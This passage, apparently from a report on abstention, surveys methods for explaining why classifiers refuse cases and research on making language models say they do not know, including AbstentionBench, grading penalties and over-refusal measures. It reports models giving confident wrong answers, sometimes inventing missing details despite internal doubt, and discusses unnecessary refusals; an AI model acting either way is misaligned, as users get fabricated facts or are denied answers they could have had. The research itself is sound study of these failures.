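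Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, argue that a system should explain its refusals as well as its answers. While the explanation of an answer justifies that answer, the explanation of a refusal should show an expert where the uncertainty comes from, so that the expert can decide how to proceed. Researchers have studied explanations of refusals much less than explanations of answers. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* lists only four papers on the subject, three of them led by André Artelt of Bielefeld University.

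### Two refusals with the same score

A low confidence score, as the Future of Life Institute pointed out, does not distinguish a borderline case from an unfamiliar one. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, study classifiers that store typical examples, called prototypes, and give each new case the label of the nearest one. One confidence score for these classifiers uses the squared distance *d*₁ to the nearest prototype and the squared distance *d*₂ to the nearest prototype with a different label:

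score = (*d*₂ − *d*₁) / (*d*₂ + *d*₁)

Suppose the prototype results for a blood test are 100 for healthy patients and 110 for ill ones, and the software gives no answer for any case that scores below 0.5.

| Patient's value | *d*₁ | *d*₂ | Score | Nearest value that would get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104.75 | 22.6 | 27.6 | 0.10 | 103.7 |
| 5 | 9,025 | 11,025 | 0.10 | 86.3 |

The software withholds an answer for both patients and gives them the same score. The first patient lies between the two prototypes and needs a different test. The second patient's value of 5 is so far from both prototypes that it is probably a typing error, so a nurse should check the entry.

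The last column gives a counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change to a case that would have led to a different result, here an answer instead of a refusal. The first patient's value would have to change by about 1 and the second's by about 81, so this explanation distinguishes the two cases, which the score does not. Real classifiers use many measurements, and the paper shows how to calculate the smallest change efficiently for this type of classifier. In its medical example, a cancer detection system could explain a refusal by reporting that a combination of blood values is very unusual.

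### Matching the message to the cause

The X-ray software from the earlier sections could refuse an image for at least six reasons.

| Cause | What the software detects | Message | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the conditions of use | The file gives the patient's age as 9 | "Tested on adults only." | A radiologist reads the image without the software |
| Poor quality | The exposure is below the minimum | "Image too dark." | The radiographer retakes it at once |
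| Two answers nearly tied | Collapsed lung 48%, healthy 46% | "Fits a collapsed lung and a healthy one almost equally well." | The radiologist orders another view or a CT scan |
| Unfamiliar case | The novelty score fails its threshold | "Unlike the training images." | A specialist reads the image |
| Conflicting evidence | A line looks like the edge of a collapsed lung, but blood vessels continue beyond it | "Possible lung edge, but vessels visible beyond it." | A radiologist checks these two findings |
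| Missing evidence | The file contains no earlier X-ray | "No earlier image to compare." | Staff look for the earlier image |

Several causes can occur together, so the order of the checks matters. The software should check the conditions of use first, so that staff don't retake a dark X-ray of a child when the software is only meant for adults. It should check image quality before novelty, because a very dark image also differs from most training images and could otherwise be sent to a specialist, who would only ask for a better one.

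Each message should also claim no more than the measurement behind it supports. A high novelty score shows that the image is unusual, but attributing it to a "rare deformity" would be a guess, because a coin in the patient's pocket can also raise the score.

When the software refuses a case because of a fixed rule, such as a minimum age, the rule is the reason. The reason is harder to find when a network combines thousands of features into a score and the score is too low. Someone then has to reconstruct the reason and may get it wrong.

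### Reconstructing a reason from nearby cases

*Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) describes a method that works with any software that can refuse a case. The method submits cases and records which ones the software refuses, without looking inside the software.

Suppose the software predicts liver scarring from 12 measurements and refuses a patient with a blood glucose of 14 and a body mass index (BMI) of 31. The method has four steps:

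1. It creates variants of the patient's record, say 1,000, by varying the measurements around their actual values.
2. It submits the variants and labels each one accepted or refused. Suppose the software refuses 600.
3. It fits a small decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict these labels. The first question might be whether glucose is above 11. The software refused 480 of the 500 variants above 11 and 120 of the 500 below. For those below, the tree might ask whether BMI is above 35. The software refused 110 of the 150 variants above 35 and only 10 of the other 350.
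4. It reads an explanation off the tree, either as a list of important measurements or as the smallest change that would lead to acceptance.

The importance of a measurement depends on how well its questions separate refused variants from accepted ones. If a share *q* of a group is refused, the group's impurity is 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is zero when the software treats every variant in the group alike. The impurity of all 1,000 variants is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The glucose question lowers the average impurity to 0.22, and the BMI question then lowers it to 0.12. Glucose therefore accounts for about 71% of the total reduction and BMI for about 29%.

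The smallest change is to lower glucose from 14 to 11. It does not mention BMI, because this patient's BMI is already below 35.

### How often the explanations find the cause

Artelt and colleagues tested the explanations on refusals with a known cause. They used four datasets, on wines, breast tumours, liver disease and pregnancies, with three types of classifier. In each test they added random noise to 30% of the features and explained only the cases that the software had accepted before the noise and refused afterwards.

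The lists of important features contained between 18% and 58% of the disturbed features, depending on the data and the classifier, with an average of 46% over the twelve combinations. The smallest changes contained between 4% and 50%, with an average of 31%. Artelt and colleagues attribute the low figures partly to their preference for short explanations, which leave things out.

The figures do not measure how many of the named features were wrong. The breast tumour data have 30 features, so the noise affected nine. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, the method found 50% of the nine. In a separate test without added noise, its lists for the same data and classifier had about five features. A list of five could contain at most 56% of the nine, and five features picked at random would contain 17% on average. If the lists were as long here, most of the features they named had been disturbed.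 The noise in some features may also have had no effect on the refusal, in which case a good explanation should leave those features out.

A more serious problem is that the tree's prediction can differ from the software's decision in the case it is meant to explain. With the liver data and a nearest-neighbour classifier, the tree reproduced only 31% of the refusals in the test without noise. For the other 69%, any reason taken from the tree would explain a refusal that the tree did not predict. Developers can easily check whether the two match and withhold the reason when they don't.

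*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) extends this idea by training a system to reject low-quality explanations. One measure of quality it mentions is stability, or how much explanations of the same prediction differ or even conflict. A hospital could test this by running the four steps several times with different random variants. If glucose ranks first in one run and cholesterol in the next, the system should display neither.

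A wrong reason can be worse than none because it sends the operator to fix the wrong thing, while a refusal without a reason leaves the operator free to look for the problem. A supplier should therefore repeat the noise test on its own product before showing reconstructed reasons to users. The test would not show whether the reasons help people. Artelt and colleagues did not study this and describe it as unclear.

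### Changes that would make no difference

A semifactual explanation names a change that would not have altered the result. In *Even if*, Artelt and Hammer (2022) give the example of a loan applicant who would have been rejected even if she had earned $500 more a month and had no second credit card. They apply this idea to software that refuses to answer.

Their method looks for a variant of the case that the software would still refuse, with at least as much certainty as before. The variant should differ from the original in few features but by a large amount, because a user learns little from knowing that a patient's result would be the same if she weighed 100 grams less. The method then looks for variants that change other features, so the user gets several different explanations.

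In tests on the same four datasets, the method found valid explanations in nearly every case for most combinations, but in only 40% to 60% of cases for some. The explanations contained 8% to 21% of the disturbed features. Artelt and Hammer take this as a good sign, since a semifactual should name features that do not matter. But the evidence is weak, because an explanation that changes one feature out of 30 will miss most of the nine disturbed ones whichever feature it changes.

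These explanations can save effort. A radiographer who learns that the software would refuse a child's X-ray even if it were perfectly exposed will not retake it. The explanations can also mislead people without stating anything false. Artelt and Hammer warn of an "evil" use, in which a semifactual convinces people that they can't change the result. For example, a bank could truthfully tell an applicant that a higher income would not have avoided the referral, but leave out that one missing payslip caused it. Artelt and Hammer suggest adding a recommendation of what would help, and an organisation could include one in every such message.

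### Showing a less doubtful version of the case

The counterfactuals described so far are meant to get a case past a threshold. *Getting a CLUE* (2020) presents a method that searches for changes to the input that would make a model less uncertain, whether or not the model would have refused the case. If a handwritten digit could be a 4 or a 9, the method might close the gap at the top of the digit and show the result next to the original. The user can then see that the gap caused the doubt.

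A second network keeps the changes realistic by compressing and rebuilding inputs, like the reconstruction methods described earlier. The method searches the compressed versions for one that lowers the uncertainty. Searching the inputs directly could produce a pattern of scattered dots that makes the classifier confident but means nothing to a person.

One uncertain case can have several such versions, since closing the gap makes the digit a 9 and widening the gap makes it a 4. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) therefore generates a set of different versions within a fixed distance of the original. It also offers a summary across many cases, which an auditor could use to find features that often cause uncertainty. The paper argues that developers should explain a model's uncertainty before they explain its prediction.

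In the user study for *Getting a CLUE*, people predicted the model's behaviour better after seeing CLUE's explanations. This is useful evidence because most other methods in this section were not tested with users, but predicting a model's behaviour is different from making a better decision about a patient. The method also suits ambiguous cases better than unfamiliar ones. For a patient with a rare chest deformity, a network trained on ordinary chests would probably rebuild the image without the deformity. This could show a radiologist where the unusual part is, but nobody can act on the suggested change.

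### Reasons built from named attributes

Developers can build a system so that each refusal comes with a reason, instead of reconstructing one afterwards. Kronenberger and Haselhoff (2020) did this for 43 types of German traffic sign in *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models*. Their network predicts the type of sign and recognises attributes such as colours, shapes, digits and symbols. The system then lists every type that fits those attributes and accepts the prediction only if it is the only type on the list.

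| Types that fit the attributes | Result | Possible message for a predicted 80 km/h sign |
|---|---|---|
| Only the predicted type | Accept | – |
| The predicted type and others | Refuse | "Could also be a 60 sign." |
| Only other types | Refuse | "The digits are those of a 60 sign." |
| None | Refuse | "The digit 8 is missing." |

Kronenberger and Haselhoff compared several ways to connect the two tasks. In one version, the network predicted the attributes separately from the type. In another, it also used the predicted type to predict the attributes. The last column of the next table is calculated from the others.

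| How the network predicts attributes | Accuracy on all signs | Signs refused | Accuracy on accepted signs | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately from the type | 92.3% | 15.1% | 98.1% | 79% |
| From the predicted type and each other | 92.0% | 10.2% | 95.3% | 47% |

The attributes were more accurate when the network used the predicted type, but they were a worse check on the prediction. This is plausible because a network that has classified a sign as an 80 is more likely to detect an 8. The same concern applies to any system that answers first and then produces reasons to fit the answer.

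The most accurate version predicted a sign's type from its attributes, rather than the reverse. It was 98.0% accurate on all signs and 99.4% accurate on the 88% it accepted.

Road authorities design traffic signs to differ in a few obvious ways, which makes them an easy case for this approach. A radiologist could also name attributes of a collapsed lung, but experts would have to label those attributes in thousands of images, and some diagnoses depend on patterns that nobody has named.

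### Explanations with a proof

Fernandes and Rocha's method, called MINABRO, gives a mathematical guarantee. It finds the smallest set of features that is enough to keep a case refused, whatever values the other features take within their permitted ranges. It works for linear models with two labels, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

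The model gives no decision when its score falls between a lower threshold *t*₋ and an upper threshold *t*₊. To test a set of features, the method fixes them at their actual values and calculates the lowest and highest scores possible as the other features vary. The set explains the refusal if both scores stay between the thresholds.

Suppose a bank scales income, debt and years at the current address from 0 to 1 and calculates *s* = 4 × income − 3 × debt + 0.5 × years. It refuses to decide when *s* is between −1 and 1. An applicant scores 0.6 for income, 0.8 for debt and 0.5 for years at her address, so *s* is 0.25 and the bank makes no decision.

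| Features held fixed | Lowest possible *s* | Highest possible *s* | Enough to explain the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.6 | 2.9 | No |
| Debt | −2.4 | 2.1 | No |
| Years at address | −2.75 | 4.25 | No |
| Income and debt | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

The explanation is that the applicant's income and debt have opposite effects that almost cancel out. The time she has lived at her address cannot change that. This explanation describes the conflicting evidence clearly, and the bank can prove that it describes the model correctly.

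With more features there are too many sets to test one by one, so MINABRO treats the search as an optimisation problem. The problem is hard in theory, but solving it on an ordinary laptop processor took less than 6 milliseconds on average for nine of the ten datasets Fernandes and Rocha tried. The tenth, which consists of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, took 167 milliseconds.

The explanations can be too long to use. On data about diabetes, every explanation of a refusal contained all eight features, so a doctor would learn only that all of them mattered. On a set of emails, explanations averaged 44 of 57 features. For one refused image of a digit, the smallest explanation had 417 of the 784 pixels, some of which may lie outside the written strokes. An older method with the same guarantee needed 495 pixels. On the breast tumour data, however, two of the 30 features were enough.

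Explanations of refusals were longer than explanations of answers for most of the data, probably because the fixed features must keep the score from crossing two thresholds instead of one. The guarantee also adds length because it covers combinations of values that never occur, such as an email in which every listed word is frequent. Anchors, a popular method that relies on random samples, used about two features for refused emails but offers no guarantee. On the handwritten digits, its explanations of refusals contained no features.

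MINABRO works only with linear models, so it can't be used with most systems that read images or text. Fernandes and Rocha suggest that a linear model could approximate a complex one near a single case, much as Artelt and colleagues use a tree. The proof would then apply to the approximation, and the complex model might still have refused the case for another reason.

### Missing evidence in job interviews

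An answer can be too weak to act on because nobody asked the right question. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, studies this problem in automated job interviews. If a candidate doesn't mention testing software, that does not show that she fails to test it, whereas saying that she never tests would be evidence against her.

A numerical score can hide whether a candidate answered poorly or left topics out. Suppose a language model rates candidates' answers from 1 to 4 on three criteria. A candidate with ratings of 4, 1 and 1 has the same average as one with 2, 2 and 2, but the first may have given one excellent answer and left out the other two topics. A follow-up question could help the first candidate much more.

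Alsayed's system has a language model classify the evidence on each of three criteria as positive, negative or insufficient, and then applies fixed rules. If the evidence on any criterion is negative, the system recommends not advancing the candidate. If the evidence on all three is positive, it recommends advancing them. Otherwise it defers, making no recommendation. It also checks that the candidate said the words the model quotes as evidence. Finally, it compares three differently worded versions of the same answer. If an annotator has judged the versions equivalent, the system makes a recommendation only if it would make the same one for all three.

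Alsayed compared this with a simpler system that advances candidates with an average score of at least 3, rejects those at 1.5 or below, and defers the rest. The final test used 216 invented answers, with another set of labels as the reference.

| Method | Answers with a recommendation | Recommendations that differ from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 71.3% | 1.95% (3 of 154) |
| Evidence rules | 92.6% | 4.5% (9 of 200) |
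| Evidence rules and check of quotations | 90.3% | 4.1% (8 of 195) |
| Evidence rules, quotations and wording | 85.2% | 3.8% (7 of 184) |

Recommendations were no more accurate with the evidence rules than with the average score, though the two are hard to compare because they answered different numbers of cases. The wording check withheld 11 recommendations, ten of which agreed with the reference. All ten came from groups in which the system had advanced two versions and deferred the third. The check did better in an earlier round, when 11 of the 26 recommendations it withheld differed from the reference.

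These numbers are weak evidence about real hiring. A language model wrote the answers and a model of the same family produced most of the reference labels, so the answers and labels may contain the same mistakes. The quotation check confirms only that the candidate used certain words, and those words may not support the conclusion drawn from them.

The advantage of the evidence rules is that the system can state which criterion lacks evidence when it defers. A recruiter can then ask about that criterion, and a candidate can point to the part of her answer that the system overlooked. Alsayed warns that this requires a route for getting more evidence, a person responsible for the new assessment and a way to challenge the result. Without these, a deferral leaves the candidate waiting. The study did not test any of them.

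### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

Even a correct explanation can leave people with false beliefs. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They showed the participants three kinds of explanation and asked questions about each, including some that the explanation did not give enough information to answer.

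Participants usually understood what an explanation showed but rarely noticed what it left out. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones for the original score. This does not follow, because a counterfactual shows the easiest way to change a result. Four people saw that a feature had lowered the score and concluded that the applicant should increase that feature, although the explanation did not show what an increase would do. Additional explanations on the same screen did not reliably correct these mistakes, and some participants thought the explanations confirmed their conclusions.

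Xuan and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 316 people. One group saw an explanation with a short note on its meaning. A second group could also question a chatbot that pointed out when the explanation could not answer a question. For the third group, the chatbot also provided another explanation that could answer it. Everyone then answered ten questions without the chatbot, and the right answer to six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

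For explanations that list each feature's contribution to a score, the groups got 49%, 62% and 76% of the questions right. These figures and the separate results for the four answerable questions imply that the groups recognised unanswerable questions about 37%, 50% and 73% of the time. The two groups with a chatbot also spent about six minutes longer on the study, which may explain part of their gain. The extra time can't explain much of the difference between those two groups, since they took almost equally long.

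The study was about explanations of scores, but similar mistakes are likely when a system refuses to answer. A patient who hears that the software would have given an answer if her glucose had been 11 may think that glucose is the main sign of her liver disease, or that the answer would have been good news, though the message implies neither. An operator may also take a referral as a sign that something is wrong with the patient. A busy nurse has no time to question a chatbot, so the message should rule out the most likely mistake. For example, "Image too dark" could continue with "This is not a sign of disease."

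### Reasons that reveal too much

A precise reason can also help people cheat. Artelt and colleagues give the example of an email filter that blocks messages it classifies as malicious with high confidence and refers uncertain ones to a person. A criminal who learns which change would make the filter accept an uncertain message as harmless can make that change to avoid the human check. A company using such a filter can give the full explanation to its security staff and tell the recipient only that the message needs care.

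Keeping the reasons secret offers limited protection, however. The method of Artelt and colleagues requires only submitting cases and seeing which ones the software refuses, so anyone who can submit thousands of test messages can work out the reasons. A company that worries about this also has to limit how many cases an outsider can submit.

The risk of giving a reason depends on what it contains. "You would have received an answer with an income of £31,400" reveals a threshold, so the next applicant could simply claim that amount. "We have no proof of your income for March" reveals almost nothing about the model, and the bank can check the payslip when it arrives. The second reason is also easier to contest, because an applicant knows whether she sent her payslip but cannot find out whether £31,400 is the right figure. Suppliers may well have good reasons to keep thresholds and weights secret,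 but those reasons don't justify withholding the facts about a person's own case.

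## Getting language models to say they do not know

The systems described so far have one task and a short list of possible answers. A language model accepts any question and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developer cannot list conditions of use as a maker of X-ray software can, because the model's accuracy varies from one fact to the next. The same model may give Einstein's birthday correctly and invent one for a local councillor. The two questions look alike, so screening by novelty score would let both through.

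*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It would never invent a fact, but it would be useless for any other question. A model that handles open questions has to decide case by case whether to answer, and its initial training pushes it towards answering.

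In that initial training, the model learns to predict a large body of text, in which "She was born on" nearly always continues with a date. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom were at OpenAI, prove that this leads to plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, even if every sentence in the text is true. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the model's error rate will be at least roughly the share that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The proof covers only this first stage, and developers can train the model to abstain afterwards.

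### How grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist through the later training because of the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On average, a model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits doubt, even if each guess has only a 1% chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than an answer with factual errors.

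Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, then:

expected score of answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when the probability of being correct, *p*, is greater than the confidence target, *t*. At a target of 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and abstaining scores 0. A guess at 60% confidence therefore scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average.

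| Chance of being right | No penalty | *t* = 0.5, penalty 1 | *t* = 0.75, penalty 3 | *t* = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give 3 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version in *Nature*.)

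This is Chow's rule again, with the penalty for an error stated in the question. The best level of caution depends on the penalty, and stating the penalty lets the model adjust to it rather than guess.

The 2026 paper shows the effect on two OpenAI models, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
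| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it makes nearly four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. When the models are told that only right answers count, GPT-5-mini guesses too and moves ahead.

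The experiment changed the models' instructions but not their training, so it doesn't show that new grading rules would lead developers to build more honest models. Separate research on training, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that rewarding a model only for correct answers often makes its confidence less accurate and increases its wrong answers on other kinds of question. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence target. A hospital would have to include one in the standing instructions that accompany every question, and choose it according to the harm an error could do.

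### Four ways to estimate the chance of being right

A threshold of 75% is useful only if something estimates whether an answer reaches it.

A language model calculates a probability for each token it writes, and software can use the average or the lowest of these as a confidence score. This takes almost no extra computation if the supplier makes the probabilities available. However, they depend on the wording as well as the fact. A model may split its probability among "Paris", "It is Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so each gets a low score even though all three give the same answer. In a long answer, averaging can hide a doubtful date that takes up only two of fifty tokens.

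The user can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This adds only a few tokens and works with any model, but the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer, and ordinary training does little to make it accurate. *Beyond Binary Rewards* adds a Brier score to the training reward. The score penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If it states 60%, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it states 100%, the penalty is 0.40, so stating 60% gives a higher reward. In a related method, P(True), the user asks the model whether its own answer is true and takes the probability it assigns to the token "true" as its confidence.

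**Disagreement among repeated answers.** Software asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups, called semantic entropy. If ten answers all name Paris in different words, the semantic entropy is 0. If the question asks for a person's birthday and five answers give one date, three another and two a third, it is about 1.5 bits. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that the method works because a model without the relevant knowledge often gives incompatible answers to the same question. The method requires several answers and a way to compare their meanings. It misses any mistake that the model makes every time, just as comparing the members of an ensemble misses a mistake they all make.

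A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is right, using the model's activations, which are the numbers it calculates as it processes text. To train a probe, a developer needs access to the activations and a set of answers marked right or wrong. The probe adds very little computation to each answer, but the developer has to retrain it when the model changes. A probe trained on trivia questions may also do badly on questions about drug doses.

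The best signal depends on the task. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three sets of factual questions. When answers were withheld based on token probabilities, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 85% when semantic entropy was used. On mathematics problems, semantic entropy had no such advantage. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) scored how well each signal separated problems a small model could solve from those it could not, with 1 as a perfect score. The lowest token probability from one answer scored 0.76, and semantic entropy from five answers 0.75.

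A hospital that rents a model over the internet may not have access to its token probabilities or activations. The hospital can still ask the model how confident it is, or ask the same question several times and compare the answers, though each repeat adds to the cost.

### Familiar names and invented facts

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, partly explains why a model abstains in one case and invents an answer in another. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, broke the activations of Google's Gemma 2 models into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. Some features responded to names of athletes, films, cities and songs about which the model could recall facts, and others to names it did not recognise. Strengthening the features for unknown names made the chat model refuse to answer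 questions about famous ones, while strengthening the features for known names made it invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. When someone asks a question, features for "can't answer" are active by default.
2. If the model recognises the name in the question, features for known names suppress that default.
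3. The model then answers, using whatever facts about the name it can retrieve.

The mechanism fails when the name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. Recognition of the name suppresses the refusal, and the model gives a plausible answer instead. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. A model may therefore be less likely to invent facts about someone with no public profile than about someone who is slightly well known.

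Later work supports the more general finding that a model can contain information about its limits and still give an answer that does not reflect it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often fail to abstain on unsolvable problems even though their internal states distinguish these from solvable ones. Zhang and colleagues' probes also found useful signals in three models from two other families. Neither study tested whether familiar names cause the failure, and Anthropic traced individual questions in a single model, so it is uncertain how many hallucinations this mechanism explains.

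### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Meta's research laboratory, where they worked, released the benchmark publicly. It covers six reasons to abstain:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question assumes something false
- the answer may have changed since training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
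- the context lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intention is unclear

One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The researchers created some of the mathematics and science questions by taking solvable problems and deleting the information that came before the final question.

An answer counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the problem or declined. A smaller language model classified the answers and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

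Models abstained nearly perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better. Versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) abstained about equally well.

Reasoning training made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where the same training had raised accuracy. Letting one of the models reason for longer improved its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer, sometimes by making up the missing detail. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that abstention fell because reasoning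 training typically rewards correct final answers and includes few unanswerable questions.

Telling the models when to abstain helped both kinds of model and did not cause many unnecessary refusals. It is an obvious first step for an organisation, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current products. The comparison between paired models is more likely to remain useful, because it isolates the effect of a kind of training that developers still use.

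### Counting unnecessary refusals

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of unanswerable questions. Refusing questions that it could have answered is called over-refusal, and a fair test has to include answerable questions to measure it. (Refusals for reasons of safety or copyright are a separate matter.)

AbstentionBench uses two measures. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Precision is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose a test has 40 unanswerable questions and 60 answerable ones:

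| Model | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains on answerable | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 30 | 10 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Refuses everything | 40 | 60 | 100% | 40% | 57% |

Kirichenko and colleagues concentrated on recall because precision was generally high in their tests. But precision falls when unanswerable questions are rare, just as the share of an input check's alarms that are true falls when the inputs it should catch are rare. If only 4 of 100 questions at a clinic were unanswerable, the selective model's precision would be 16%.

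These measures treat a question as either answerable or not. But whether declining an answerable question counts as over-refusal depends on whether the model would have got it right. The figures for GPT-5-mini allow a rough estimate. When told to guess, it answered an additional 62% or so of the test questions, which raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. About one in eleven of the answers it had withheld would therefore have been right, so very few of its refusals were over-refusals at any reasonable threshold.

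### Training a model to judge itself

Yang and colleagues trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger model. They first let each model try every problem five times. They labelled a mathematics problem solvable if at least one attempt was right. For multiple-choice science questions, where lucky guesses are common, they required three correct attempts.

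The study then compared two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the labels, which could badly damage the ability it was supposed to judge. Models trained on the labels alone kept on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote out a reason and a decision, and earned a reward if the decision matched the label. These models kept all of their original performance on average. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the score for separating solvable from unsolvable mathematics problems rose from 0.51 to 0.80, slightly above the scores of methods that need complete answers first.

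The overall rate of referrals is a poor test of self-assessment because a model can refer about the right number of problems but choose the wrong ones. A fine-tuned version of this model chose to solve 82.4% of problems and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its decisions were right because it often chose the wrong problems. If it had attempted every problem, 81.8% of its decisions would have been right.

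The labels are too lenient for many decision-support uses. A model that solves a problem once in five attempts counts as able to solve it, but a user who asks once has an 80% chance of getting a wrong answer. A hospital would want a label based on four or five right answers out of five, and would have to check that self-assessment still works with that stricter label.

### Leaving the decision outside the model

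Another drawback of training a model to abstain is that it fixes how often the model answers. Zhang and colleagues retrained models with one such method, TruthRL, using three different rewards for abstaining. In eight of nine settings, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points. A hospital that wanted more caution about drug doses than about visiting hours could not easily get that from a single model.

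The alternative is to let the model answer everything and have separate software withhold answers below a confidence threshold. To compare the two approaches fairly, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that both answered the same share of questions. They then distinguished between reducing errors by improving the answers and reducing them by withholding wrong ones.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and software withholds 30 of its answers, 24 of which are wrong. The remaining 70 answers include 16 errors, an error rate of 23%. If training had also corrected 5 of those 16, there would be 11 errors, or 16%, even though the software would be no better at choosing which answers to withhold.

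When TruthRL abstained, the original model would have been wrong 84% of the time, compared with 85% for the answers that semantic entropy withheld. TruthRL's advantage came from better answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to answer correctly, then used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. At equal coverage, this method's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8 to 9 points lower than that of two other abstention methods.

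The small lead over TruthRL came entirely from one reasoning model, where the gap was 5 points. The new method was slightly worse on the other two. All three models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the questions had short factual answers. The result still favours the separate threshold, because it performs about as well as TruthRL and an operator can change it at any time.

Zhang and colleagues' work also qualifies the argument about grading. Their training gave wrong answers and abstentions the same low reward, the practice Kalai and colleagues criticise. The resulting models could still be used in a system that abstained well, because separate software decided when to abstain. The training did weaken some of the models' own confidence signals, especially in Llama, but refitting the probe largely made up for this. People who use a model without such software do not get this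 protection.

### Frontier models under a stated penalty

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models. They also tested a simple check where the model answers twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they agree, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise, the model abstains. The table is calculated from the published scores, so each figure may be off by a point or two.

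| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Claude Opus 4.5 abstained far more often than the others, but about 45% of the answers it gave were wrong, a similar share to GPT-5 and Grok 4. The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors. The remaining errors include ones that a model made twice, which is a known weakness of checking by repeated answers.

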